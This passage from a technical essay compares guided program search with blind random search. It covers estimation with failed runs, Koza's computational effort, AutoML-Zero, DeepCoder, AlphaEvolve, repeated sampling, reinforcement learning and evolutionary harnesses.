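Most experiments stop each run at some limit, so the number of tries a failed run would have needed is unknown. Suppose a system makes ten runs of up to 2,000 tries each. Four succeed, after 200, 500, 900 and 1,400 tries, and six fail. Averaging only the successes gives 750 tries, and counting the failures as successes at the limit gives 1,500, but both are too low. The correct estimate is the total number of tries divided by the number of successes, or 15,000/4 = 3,750. This is the restart formula applied to the data, so it estimates the average number of tries needed for a success when the search starts again after every 2,000 failed tries. It doesn't show what would happen if the failed runs continued.

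If all ten runs fail, the chance of success per run is below 26 percent with 95 percent confidence, and the expected number of tries with restarts is above 7,700. This puts an upper limit on the speedup, whereas a blind search with no successes puts a lower limit on it. If both searches fail, the data don't limit the speedup in either direction.

With so few runs, the success rate is very uncertain. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) favours a Bayesian estimate, which gives a range of plausible rates. If every rate is considered equally likely before the runs, four successes in ten give a 95 percent range of 17 to 69 percent.

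### What to report

Willemsen reviewed 17 auto-tuning papers and found that 12 left out the time spent tuning and 9 didn't say when the search stopped. Without such details, readers can't check a claimed speedup. A report should state:

- the search space, and the probabilities with which blind search draws from it;
- the score or test that counts as success;
- how the researchers estimated the blind cost, how many blind successes they saw, and whether the figure is an estimate, a lower limit or an upper limit;
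- the unit of cost, such as candidates or processor time;
- the number of runs, including failures, with the limit and restart rule for each;
- the result for each task, as well as any average;
- the uncertainty from both sides of the ratio.

Suppose researchers find ten solutions in 100 million blind tries, and their system has the four successes in ten runs described above. Blind search needs about 10 million tries per solution and the system, with restarts, needs 3,750, so the speedup is about 2,700, or 11.4 bits. Because both estimates rest on so few successes, the true speedup could easily be three times higher or lower.

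## How much faster than random search is evolution?

Evolutionary program search keeps a collection of programs, makes random changes to the better ones and discards the rest. Like blind search, it needs no knowledge of the task, but it uses earlier programs' scores to choose what to try next. Its measured speedup over random search ranges from less than 1, where evolution was slower, to tens of thousands.

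*AutoML-Zero*, by Real and colleagues, uses one of the simplest versions:

1. Fill a population with P programs, either random or empty.
2. Pick T of them at random and select the one with the best score as the parent.
3. Copy the parent and, nine times out of ten, mutate the copy. A mutation adds or removes an instruction, rewrites a whole part of the program at random, or changes one detail, such as the memory address an instruction reads.
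4. Score the new program, add it to the population and remove the oldest one.
5. Return to step 2.

The tournament size T was usually 10, and the population size P was between 100 and 1,000. The search always removes the oldest program, so a good program survives only through its copies. Newer systems use a language model to propose changes to programs instead of making them at random.

Genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza popularised in the 1990s, usually represents programs as trees and replaces the whole population in each generation. It also relies on crossover, which replaces a branch of one parent program with a branch from another. Real and colleagues tried a preliminary form of crossover, but it didn't help.

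### Koza's computational effort

To allow for failed runs, Koza proposed a measure that *Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2007) extends to other kinds of random search. It assumes that every run stops after i generations and that a new one starts after each failure, and it counts the candidates needed to succeed at least once with probability z, usually 99 percent. Let M be the population size and P(M, i) the share of runs that succeed by generation i. The chance that R runs all fail is (1 − P(M, i))^R. Setting this equal to 1 − z gives

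R = ln(1 − z) / ln(1 − P(M, i)),

and the number of candidates is

I(M, i, z) = M × i × R, with R rounded up.

The computational effort, E, is the smallest value of I over all generations i. It is the amount of computation needed when runs stop at the generation that minimizes I.

*An Empirical Study on the Accuracy of Computational Effort in Genetic Programming* (Barrero, R-Moreno and colleagues, 2011) calculated E for four standard tasks, running three of them 100,000 times each. In one, a program has to steer an artificial ant along a trail of food. With a population of 500, 13.2 percent of runs had succeeded by generation 50. R is then 32.6, which rounds up to 33, and I is 500 × 50 × 33 = 825,000. Stopping runs earlier lowers I to a minimum of 490,000, which is E. In a harder task, a program has to determine whether an even number of its four inputs are 1. With a population of 4,000,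 6.1 percent of runs succeeded, so R is 74 and I is 14.8 million. This is also E, so the best stopping point was the last generation tested, and longer runs might have lowered E further.

E covers only the system's side of a speedup, so the number of tries blind search needs must be calculated for the same 99 percent chance of success. If the density of solutions is p, that number is about 4.6/p, while the average number of tries to find a solution is 1/p. Dividing 1/p by E would therefore understate the speedup by a factor of about 4.6.

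The main criticism of E is that estimates from few runs are unreliable. Barrero and colleagues simulated smaller experiments by drawing runs from their large collection. With 50 runs, a common number, most estimates for the ant task fell between 0 and 1.5 million. With 500 runs, most fell between 300,000 and 700,000. *An Analysis of Koza's Computational Effort Statistic for Genetic Programming* (Christensen and Oppacher, 2002) found that the estimates also tend to be too low, by 25 percent or more at common settings. One reason is that E is the minimum of many noisy values, which favours a generation where the runs did well by chance. Christensen and Oppacher warned that other researchers might be unable to match published results when repeating the experiments with more runs.

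Rounding R up has the opposite effect. It added about 5 percent to E in the easiest of the four tasks, but researchers can leave R unrounded. In the doctoral thesis *Reliability of performance measures in tree-based Genetic Programming*, Fernández Barrero (2011) concluded that researchers should stop using E and report the success probability or the average number of evaluations to a solution. The formula is still in use, though. *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy* (2026) applies it to machine learning, counting training steps instead of candidates.

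### What AutoML-Zero measured

Real and colleagues measured the performance of both evolution and random search. They used data in which the output was either a weighted sum of eight inputs (linear) or that sum plus a constant (affine). For each kind of data, they searched either for a whole learning algorithm or for just the part that learns. They accepted a candidate if its average error was lower than a hand-designed algorithm's.

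For linear regression, where one algorithm in 10 million was acceptable, Real and colleagues gave evolution the same total number of evaluations as random search, split into experiments of 10,000 programs each. They counted at most one success per experiment because a population can fill up with copies of one good program. This biases the result against evolution, but evolution still succeeded five times as often per program tested, a speedup of 5, or 2.3 bits. At that rate, about one experiment in 200 succeeded.

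Evolution's advantage over blind search grew as solutions became rarer. According to *Beyond Neural Architecture Search*, a summary on deeplearning.ai, adding the constant lowers the density of solutions to about one in a trillion. In a blog post, Real and colleagues put evolution's advantage at up to "tens of thousands of times". If that figure applies to the rarest solutions, evolution needed between 10 and 100 million candidates to find one, compared with 2 million for linear regression. That is an increase of 5 to 50 times, while the number of candidates blind search needed rose 100,000 times.

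In the next task, which was nonlinear, the search had to find an algorithm that could learn from data produced by a "teacher", a small neural network with random weights. Random search found no solutions, so Real and colleagues had no density to divide by and could no longer measure the ratio. Evolution did find solutions. When it had to fit only one teacher, it rediscovered the teacher's formula and wrote the weights directly into the program. Fixed weights would not work for 100 teachers with different weights, and in that case evolution produced a form of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks.

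The researchers could get these counts only because they used a known solution to narrow the search space. They allowed only the operations that solution needs and fixed each part of the program at its length. Without these restrictions, they write, random search would not have found even the linear solutions. In the affine task, for example, each line of the learning part could use five operations, compared with 58 in the later, less restricted experiments. Over four lines, that change alone would make any particular program about 18,000 times rarer.

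The freer experiments started from empty programs and ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved algorithm beat a simple hand-designed neural network. The best algorithm distinguished between pairs of image classes with 84.1 percent accuracy, compared with 82.2 percent for the network. There is no speedup figure for these experiments because blind search would have been hopeless.

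The compute evolution needed also depended on engineering. In a smaller test, the basic method never beat the hand-designed network in 30 runs. It succeeded in about half the runs after four additions: swapping programs between processes, reusing scores for duplicate programs, training on a second set of images, and stopping poor candidates early.

### Partial progress and the needle in a haystack

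Like any search that relies on scores, evolution is faster than blind search only when the score rewards partial progress. Full genetic programming is hard to analyse, as *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) explains, so theorists often study simpler searches that use only mutation. One such search keeps a single candidate, changes one random part of it, and accepts the change unless the score falls.

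Suppose a candidate has ten parts with 100 possible values each, like the dials of Simon's safe, and the score is the number of correct parts. If k parts are still wrong, a mutation picks one of them with probability k/10 and gives it the right value with probability 1/100. The average wait for an improvement is therefore 1,000/k tries. Starting with every part wrong, the whole search takes

1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 2,900 tries.

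Blind sampling takes 10²⁰, so the speedup is about 3 × 10¹⁶, or 55 bits.

If the score instead stays at 0 until all ten parts are right, the coupling width is 10 rather than 1. The search then accepts every change and moves at random. It takes about 1 percent longer than blind sampling, mainly because one change in a hundred redraws the value that was already there.

Stimpson (2011), in *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, ran the partial-progress task with a full evolutionary system. With ten parts of 100 values each, half of the searches finished within 13,178 generations. Even at 1,000 candidates per generation, that would be only about 13 million candidates. For n parts, the number of generations grew roughly as n ln n, as does the sum above.

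Most programming tasks fall between these extremes. In *AutoML-Zero*, simple linear models with fixed weights appeared first and scored better than nothing. Later programs learned their weights, and further mutations improved how they learned. Changing how programs are scored can also help. When William Langdon redefined the ant task so that the ant had to follow the trail in roughly the right order, genetic programming did about three times better.

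### Sorting programs

Stimpson also evolved programs that sort lists of numbers, scoring each program by how close it came to putting the lists in order. He measured the density, p, separately by testing random programs. The table compares his median number of generations, multiplied by the population of 20, with the median for blind search, 0.69/p. Stimpson did not make this comparison himself. A "sorting swap" exchanges two numbers only if they are in the wrong order.

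| Instructions available | Variables | Density | Blind search, median tries | Evolution, median tries | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops and sorting swaps | 2 | 1 in 760 | 530 | 4,800 | 0.1 |
| Loops and sorting swaps | 20 | 1 in 474,000 | 328,000 | 212,000 | 1.6 |
| Jumps and sorting swaps | 2 | 1 in 386,000 | 268,000 | 602,000 | 0.4 |
| Jumps and plain swaps | 2 | 1 in 31 million | 21 million | 699,000 | 31 |

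When solutions were common, evolution was slower than blind search, partly because its population was small. With loops and five variables, raising the population from 20 to 160 cut the median number of candidates evolution needed from about 15,400 to 4,000, close to the 3,600 that blind search needed.

As Stimpson added variables, the number of generations rose roughly in proportion to 1/√p. By this rule, if solutions become 100 times rarer, evolution takes ten times as long and its speedup grows tenfold. *AutoML-Zero*'s speedup would then rise from 5 to about 1,600 when solutions become 100,000 times rarer, but the reported speedup is in the tens of thousands. The rule also failed in Stimpson's own tests when he changed the length of the programs.

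Density alone doesn't determine the speedup. The two middle rows have similar densities, yet evolution beat blind search in one and lost in the other. Stimpson tentatively suggests that the score was misleading when programs had to build loops from jumps. Such a loop took five instructions, and a mutation that broke a nearly finished loop could still raise the score by inserting a sorting swap.

### Neural architecture search

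Neural architecture search looks for good ways to connect the ready-made components of a neural network. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested random search on two standard benchmarks. The search stopped training weak designs early. On image classification, its error was 2.85 percent, compared with a published 2.89 percent for ENAS, a leading method. On predicting text, its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, was 56.4, compared with 56.3 for ENAS. Another method, DARTS, still beat this random search, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested. When the candidate designs shared one set of trained weights, random search set a new record on the text benchmark.

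ENAS and DARTS are not evolutionary methods, so the result is about guided search in general. Earlier papers had often made the random-search baseline too weak by allowing it only a few evaluations or by training every random design in full. Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 recent papers on new methods supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

Real and colleagues explain the small advantage by the density of good designs. If one design in ten is good enough, no method can have a speedup above 10. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends comparing new methods both with random search, which keeps the best of many designs, and with a single random draw. People who design a search space well have already done most of the searching, and the paper cites evidence that even one draw from such a space can do well.

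### Later comparisons with a complete list

Random search can also do well when solutions are rare. *Symbolic regression by uniform random global search* (2019) cites a study of automatic bug fixing in which random search beat genetic programming in 23 of 24 cases. Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2024), in *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, made a more exact comparison in symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits data. They listed every formula of up to 12 symbols that six operators could produce, removed the duplicates, and fitted each remaining formula to measurements of flow in rough pipes and of galaxies. This left 80,407 formulas of up to 10 symbols and about 1.08 million of up to 12.

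Genetic programming ran 50 times on each data set, testing up to 25,000 formulas per run. It was less likely to find the best short formulas than a random search that never repeated a formula. With a limit of 10 symbols, the random search has a 31 percent chance of finding the best formula within 25,000 tries. Genetic programming explored only a small part of the possible formulas because it kept testing rewritten versions of ones it had already tried.

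The baseline was stronger than ordinary random search, which would waste tries on duplicates. At 10 symbols, each formula could be written in about 50 ways on average. If every formula had exactly 50 versions, random sampling with duplicates would take only about twice as long as the baseline to find the best one. It would take longer if the best formula had fewer versions than most.

Kronberger and colleagues also ran genetic programming with a limit of 20 symbols, but the number of formulas grows exponentially with length, and they did not list every formula up to that limit. Their exact comparison therefore stops at 12 symbols, while evolution's largest measured gains, in *AutoML-Zero*, came where solutions were rarest.

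## How much do language models shorten the search?

A random mutation usually breaks a program. Language models propose changes that resemble code people have written, so more of their proposals work. In the terms of Levin's bound, a model is a proposal distribution that gives every possible program a probability, and the search is fast if programs that solve the task have a large share of the total probability. In theory, the gain over uniform sampling is enormous. Measured gains are much smaller, mainly because researchers compared their systems with searches that were already far better than blind.

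### The cost of a 300-token program

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability π(x) of a program x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, just as the probability of a path in Levin tree search is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The number of bits needed to encode x under the model, −log₂ π(x), is therefore the sum of the bits needed for each token.

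If tokens are chosen uniformly from 50,000, specifying each one takes log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits, so a particular 300-token program takes about 4,680 bits. If a model gives the right token a typical probability of 0.71, each token takes half a bit and the same program takes 150 bits. The model therefore finds this exact text about 2^4,530 times faster than blind search.

But 2^150 is about 10⁴⁵ samples, and models often solve such tasks within a few tries. They can do so because any text that works will do. The chance that one sample succeeds is

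s = the sum of π(x) over all programs x that solve the task,

and the expected number of samples is 1/s. Suppose the model succeeds once in 100 tries, which is 6.6 bits. If each working text has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁵⁰, there must be about 2^143 of them. That is less strange than it sounds. A program with 143 places where either of two wordings would do, such as a variable name or the order of two lines, has that many versions.

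Blind search benefits from this variety too. If a 60-token program solves the task and a 61st token opens a comment, the other 239 tokens can be almost anything, so blind search needs at most about 61 × 15.6 = 950 bits, plus a few for the risk that a random line break ends the comment early. The speedup for solving the task is therefore at most about 945 bits, not 4,530.

Much of the remaining speedup comes from just writing valid code. When programs are built from a small set of functions, syntax errors are impossible, so blind search needs far fewer attempts and a learned guide can shorten the search less.

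### DeepCoder

*DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) was an early experiment with a search space small enough to enumerate. Programs were written in a simple language as sequences of function calls on lists of integers, such as "keep the negative numbers, multiply by four, sort, reverse". Each task gave five input-output examples, and a program solved it by reproducing all five. From the examples, a neural network estimated the probability that the program used each of 34 building blocks. For instance, if all the outputs are in decreasing order, the program probably sorts and reverses.

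The network only ranked functions by how likely the program was to use them, and an ordinary search used the ranking in one of two ways. Depth-first search tried the more likely functions first at each step. "Sort and add" searched only programs made from the most likely functions, and whenever that failed, it added the next function and started again. For a program of five calls, the work grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of functions allowed. If the right functions are all in the top 10 of 34, the work falls by a factor of about 3.4⁵, or 450, not counting the restarts. If one of them ranks 30th, the work falls by less than a factor of two.

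The main test in *DeepCoder* used 100 programs of length five, from a space of about 10¹⁰ programs (33 bits), and a network trained on shorter programs. The table shows the time limit per task each search needed to solve a given share of the tasks, as reported in the paper. The last column, which is not from the paper, divides the best unguided time by the best guided time.

| Share solved | Depth-first, unguided | Depth-first, guided | Sort and add, unguided | Sort and add, guided | Best against best |
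|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 163 s | 24 s | 8,181 s | 9 s | 18 |
| 40% | 2,887 s | 514 s | over 10,000 s | 264 s | 11 |
| 60% | 6,832 s | 2,654 s | over 10,000 s | 4,640 s | 2.6 |

The paper's largest speedup for this test is 907 times, from 8,181 seconds to 9. Most of that comes from a poor baseline, since sort and add searches poorly without the network. Anyone without the network would have used depth-first search, and the speedup over that is 18 times, or 4.2 bits. The speedup falls to 1.4 bits when the search has to solve 60 percent of the tasks, because the harder tasks include those where the network ranked a necessary function too low.

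The unguided searches tried functions in order of their overall frequency in a collection of programs, so they were not quite blind, but they used no information about the particular task. The software tries about 3 million programs a second and can go through 10¹⁰ programs in about an hour, so this is one of the few cases where researchers could run a nearly blind search to the end.

Balog and colleagues also trained a network to write whole programs token by token. On programs of length three, it needed a time limit of 292 seconds to solve 20 percent of the tasks, while guided sort and add needed 1.3 milliseconds. Within five years, language models trained on far more code had made writing programs directly the standard approach.

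### Several changes at once

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, compared a language model with random mutation at fixing several bugs in a program at once. They put up to five bugs into a short function that determines whether an even or odd number of its four inputs are 1. The first four each replaced a variable's name with a wrong one, and the fifth made the function take the remainder after dividing by 3 instead of 2. Each method then had one step to fix all the bugs.

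The random method could only swap one element of the program for another, which suited these bugs, and Lehman and colleagues tuned its mutation rate by hand. Its success rate still fell exponentially with the number of bugs, because if it fixes each bug with probability r, it fixes n of them together with probability rⁿ. With five bugs it failed in all 100,000 tries, so with 95 percent confidence it would need more than 33,000 tries on average. The model, which had only 300 million parameters and was trained on changes that programmers submitted to GitHub, fixed all five bugs in some of its tries. It could correct the first four bugs, all misspelt names, as a single change, so its success rate hardly changed as they were added. The rate dropped at the fifth bug, which was of a different kind.

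A Python program that uses an undefined name crashes, so correcting only three of the four names does not raise the score. In Silva's terms, the coupling width is 4. The model can correct all four names at once because it reads the code. It could also use a comment in the function that explained what the function should do. The random method could not use the comment, but this advantage has little to do with search. If the score rewarded each correction separately, random mutation could make them one by one, and the model's lead would be much smaller.

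A test on real software gave a less dramatic result. In *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (2023), two styles of prompt produced 292 and 230 edits that passed all the program's tests, while two standard kinds of random edit produced 166 and 91. However, the random methods found over 50 percent more distinct edits than the better prompt. Passing the tests also shows only that an edit did no detectable harm. An evolutionary search needs edits that improve the program, and these counts don't show how many did.

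### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, was the first well-known program search to find new mathematical results with a language model. It evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, according to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). They report that FunSearch used millions of samples from small models and did not benefit from larger ones, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and does benefit from better models.

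A thousandfold drop in samples from FunSearch to AlphaEvolve would shorten the search by about 10 bits if the tasks were the same, but the two systems worked on different problems with different models and prompts. They also used very different amounts of computation per candidate. FunSearch needed each evaluation to take at most 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve could use around 100 computing hours. At those limits, a million FunSearch candidates take about 333,000 hours to evaluate and 3,000 AlphaEvolve candidates take 300,000, so cutting the number of samples by a factor of more than 300 would save only 10% of the evaluation time.

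Novikov and colleagues tested what each part of AlphaEvolve contributes by removing one at a time. They used two problems, finding ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications and fitting as many spheres as possible around a central one. Scores fell on both problems when they removed evolution, so that the model always started from the same initial program, and when they removed the background information from the prompt. On the matrix problem, scores also fell when they used only a small model, evolved only one function instead of the whole file, or stopped letting the model improve its own prompts.

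The results are curves of score against computing budget, averaged over three runs. A speedup could be calculated by comparing the budgets that two versions needed to reach the same score. If the full system reached the weaker version's final score with a quarter of the budget, it would be four times as fast up to that score. But every version in the test used a capable language model, so even the weakest was very far from blind search.

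Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. They write that searching over programs often means exploring "thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates" than ordinary local search, which improves an object by small steps. This is a general remark, not a measurement. They say the number is smaller partly because a model call takes vastly more computation than a small change to a graph, so the search can try fewer candidates.

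One example is the task of drawing as many edges as possible between 50 points without creating a triangle or a cycle of length four. The best answer is the Hoffman–Singleton graph. There are 1,225 possible edges and so 2^1,225 graphs, of which about 2^196 are the right graph with its points numbered differently. A blind search over graphs would therefore take about 2^1,029 tries. Finding a particular 300-token program that builds the graph would take about 2^4,680 tries if tokens were sampled uniformly, at 15.6 bits each. Switching to programs would help a blind search only if some program of about 65 tokens or fewer could build the graph. With a language model that encodes the 300-token program at half a bit per token, the search would take about 2^150 tries, so the improvement depends on both searching over programs and having a model that predicts them well.

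On most of the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that search for an object within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, starting from the best object so far, rather than programs that build one directly. A single program can test millions of objects. If 2,000 programs each test a million objects, the system has tried 2,000 candidates if we count programs, or 2 billion if we count objects. This choice changes the speedup by about 20 bits.

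Georgiev and colleagues measured the difference between two models. On an autocorrelation problem, they ran 50 experiments with a cheap model and 20 with a better one that cost about 15 times as much per token read and 30 times as much per token written. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, which gives the better model a one-bit advantage in calls. The cheap model was still several times less expensive overall, and beating the best published result with it cost a few dollars. The ratio of calls tends to grow on harder problems, and on one of them the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Using only the best models was sometimes worse than mixing in a cheaper one, possibly because the weaker model's ideas were more varied.

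### Costs in later systems

In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used an open-source version of AlphaEvolve to search for tables of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine crossings. They ran at least 300 iterations for each of 51 table sizes, at a cost of about $15 to $30 per size. They settled the exact maximum for three sizes where it had been unknown, including 116 ones in an 11-by-21 table. They matched the known maximum for four of the seven sizes that other researchers had already settled and fell short on the other three.

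It is unclear how efficient it is to find such a table in about 300 iterations, because nobody knows how many of the 2^231 tables of that size qualify. Multilevel splitting could probably estimate that number. A random half-full table contains about 430 forbidden blocks on average, and the procedure could lower the number allowed in stages to zero.

Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, report that their system, using a 30-billion-parameter model with downloadable weights, beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on two circle-packing problems. Running the system with this model cost roughly a tenth as much as running it with a set of leading commercial models. Across nine problems, the system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five. The cost comparison does not include AlphaEvolve.

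More samples do not always help. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a case where 100 iterations of plain AlphaEvolve-style evolution raised a score only from 0.791 to 0.797. Adding a step that searches the scientific literature for ideas led to clear further improvement. The paper attributes the stall to a shortage of good ideas. In terms of the proposal distribution, the model was too unlikely to propose useful programs until new information in the prompt raised their probability.

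Some recent systems have moved away from generating and scoring large numbers of programs. In *SailSearch* (Verma, Sarpatwar and colleagues, 2026), a researcher passes messages between two agents, one that runs experiments and one that reads the literature and questions the first one's conclusions. The three worked on Market Split, the problem of choosing zeros and ones that satisfy several equations at once. Their algorithm solved 18 of 33 benchmark problems that had been open, using two processor cores and at most a day per run.

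One of the agents suggested rewriting each problem in different but equivalent coordinates. In a test with 90 variables, the best coordinates made the search 2¹² times faster than typical ones, although identifying them required knowing the solution. This 12-bit gain describes how fast the new algorithm can search, which is separate from how much searching the agents and the researcher did to find the algorithm. A count of candidates would hardly capture that effort, since much of the work was diagnostic experiments and discussion.

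None of these systems, from FunSearch onwards, has a measured speedup over truly blind search. Their developers compared them with other model-based systems, weakened versions of themselves or the best known results. *DeepCoder* came closest to using a blind baseline. The mutation experiments used random changes, but they started from programs that were already nearly right or fully working, so they measured how many tries a short local search takes. For the 300-token program, even after a billion failed blind tries, the number that blind search needs on average could still be anywhere between about 2^28 and 2^950.

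### Repeated sampling

The model's side of the ratio is much easier to measure, by sampling many answers to each problem and counting the successes. A model's coverage is the share of problems it solves at least once in k tries, which is pass@k averaged over problems. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that coverage keeps rising over thousands of tries. On a set of real software bugs, one model solved 15.9 percent with one try per bug and 56 percent with 250. On competition programming problems, a small model solved 0.02 percent with one try per problem and 7.1 percent with 10,000.

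Coverage rises this slowly because the model's chance per try is close to zero on many problems. If every bug had the same 15.9 percent chance per try, ten tries would solve 82 percent of them. If every competition problem had a 0.02 percent chance, 10,000 tries would solve 86 percent. Brown and colleagues found that coverage often rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of tries, so each doubling of the tries adds a similar number of solved problems over a wide range.

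High coverage is useful only if an evaluator can pick out the successes, as good tests can for programs.

### Does reinforcement learning add solutions or find them sooner?

Developers improve models at tasks like these with reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, a checker marks them, and training raises the probability of the ones that passed. Researchers disagree about whether this lets a model solve new problems or only makes it quicker at problems it could already solve with enough tries.

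*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the original models usually caught up and then solved more problems when both had dozens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter original model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. The original models already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' correct answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made sampling more efficient but narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

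A made-up case with two problems shows how the curves can cross.

| | Success per try, problem A | Success per try, problem B | Coverage, 1 try | Coverage, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 80% | 0.01% | 40% | 51% |

Training makes the search for A 8 times faster, a gain of 3 bits, and the search for B 100 times slower, a loss of 6.6 bits. Averaged over the two problems, the model's search is 1.8 bits slower than before training, even though its single-try score is seven times as high.

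*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) argues that coverage overstates the original models' ability, because it counts lucky guesses as successes. This is a serious objection for some of the benchmarks in this dispute. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing finds the right one within 1,024 tries 64 percent of the time. When Wen and colleagues counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead of the original on AIME problems at every number of tries. The objection matters much less for programs with thorough tests, which are very hard to pass by luck.

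Other researchers argued that the training in earlier studies was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems. It then solved some problems that the original model never solved in any of its tries. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest, while on some mathematics tasks coverage at many tries stayed the same or fell. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on families of programming problems that the original model had failed in every try. After a long period with almost no success, accuracy suddenly rose to nearly 100 percent. This worked only with help, such as a first phase that gave credit for passing some of the tests.

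The two positions are closer than they appear, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero. If a model fails all of 1,024 tries, its chance of success per try is probably below 0.3 percent, but it need not be zero. Training that raises this chance from 2⁻⁴⁰ to one half makes an existing solution 39 bits quicker to find. For anyone with a realistic budget, that solution is also effectively new, because they would almost certainly not have found it before the training.

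Training can improve a model only if the model sometimes earns a reward. If only complete solutions count, a model with a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of success per try will almost never earn one. Partial credit and easier practice problems divide the search into smaller steps, as Solomonoff's training sequences do. Whether training includes such steps probably explains much of the disagreement about what it can achieve. Training on pass-or-fail problems that the model can already sometimes solve mostly makes known solutions more likely, whereas long training with intermediate rewards can lead to solutions the model was very unlikely to find before.

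These experiments used models far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026. The internal Claude model behind Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm produced something that no training text contained, so such systems can do more than repeat known solutions. The result doesn't show how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning, because nobody has reported how many tries the same model would have needed without it.

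## Does evolutionary search beat plain sampling from the same model?

A system such as AlphaEvolve combines a language model with a search procedure, often called a harness, that controls which earlier candidates the model sees and what it tries next. Comparing the whole system with blind search doesn't show how much each part contributes. To isolate the search procedure's effect, researchers compare the system with plain sampling, in which the same model makes many independent attempts and the best one counts. In studies from 2026, the best scores from the two methods differed by only a few percent on most tasks, but evolutionary search was clearly better on a few.

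The total speedup is the product of the two contributions:

speedup = (blind cost / sampling cost) × (sampling cost / system's cost).

Suppose one candidate in 10 million is a solution. The model alone finds one after 8,000 samples on average, and evolutionary search with the same model needs 2,000 candidates. The model then contributes a speedup over blind search of 1,250 times, or 10.3 bits, and evolutionary search contributes a further factor of 4, or 2 bits.

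These figures assume that every candidate takes the same amount of compute. In evolutionary search, the model reads earlier programs before writing a new one, so each candidate uses more tokens. If a candidate takes six times as much compute as a plain sample, the 2,000 candidates take as much as 12,000 samples, and evolutionary search is 1.5 times slower than plain sampling.

### Equal tokens and equal money

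Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, analysed 600 logged runs of three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, all using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Each evolutionary candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while each independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. A comparison that gives both methods the same number of candidates therefore gives evolutionary search about six times as many tokens.

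Oved and colleagues repeated the comparison on five tasks, giving each method the same number of tokens. Three tasks came from computer systems: scheduling servers that run language models (PRISM), sending data cheaply to many cloud locations (Cloudcast), and ordering database transactions so that they finish quickly. The other two were geometry problems. In circle packing, the goal is to place non-overlapping circles in a square to maximize the sum of their radii. In the Heilbronn problem, it is to place points in a triangle to maximize the size of the smallest triangle formed by any three of them.

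The table gives the range over the three systems. The last column, which is not from the paper, estimates how many more doublings of the number of samples plain sampling would need to catch up, if every doubling helped as much as the last one did.

| Task | Evolution's lead in best score | Gain from the last doubling of samples | Further doublings to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | below 0.5% | 0.38% | about 1 at most |
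| Cloudcast | −1% to 5% | 3.63% | about 1 at most |
| Transaction scheduling | 2% to 4% | 0.44% | 5 to 9 |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 0.00% | no estimate |
| Heilbronn | 23% to 28% | 1.37% | 15 to 18 |

Evolution's lead was 5 percent or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system, and Oved and colleagues conclude that its advantage "largely vanishes". That is true of the scores but not of the amount of search needed to reach them, because, as Armstrong pointed out, a much rarer solution can be only slightly better. Counting each doubling of the number of samples as one bit, plain sampling would need roughly 5 to 9 more bits to close a lead of 2 to 4 percent on transaction scheduling, and 15 or more to close the lead on Heilbronn. These are very rough extrapolations, and the true numbers could be much higher because later doublings usually help less than earlier ones.

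The comparison also stopped at 28 to 48 million tokens because the researchers had no more samples to compare with. Evolution was still improving at that point, so its lead might have grown with a larger budget.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared plain sampling with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system with dozens of settings, on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem. Plain sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems, tied on two and did worse on five.

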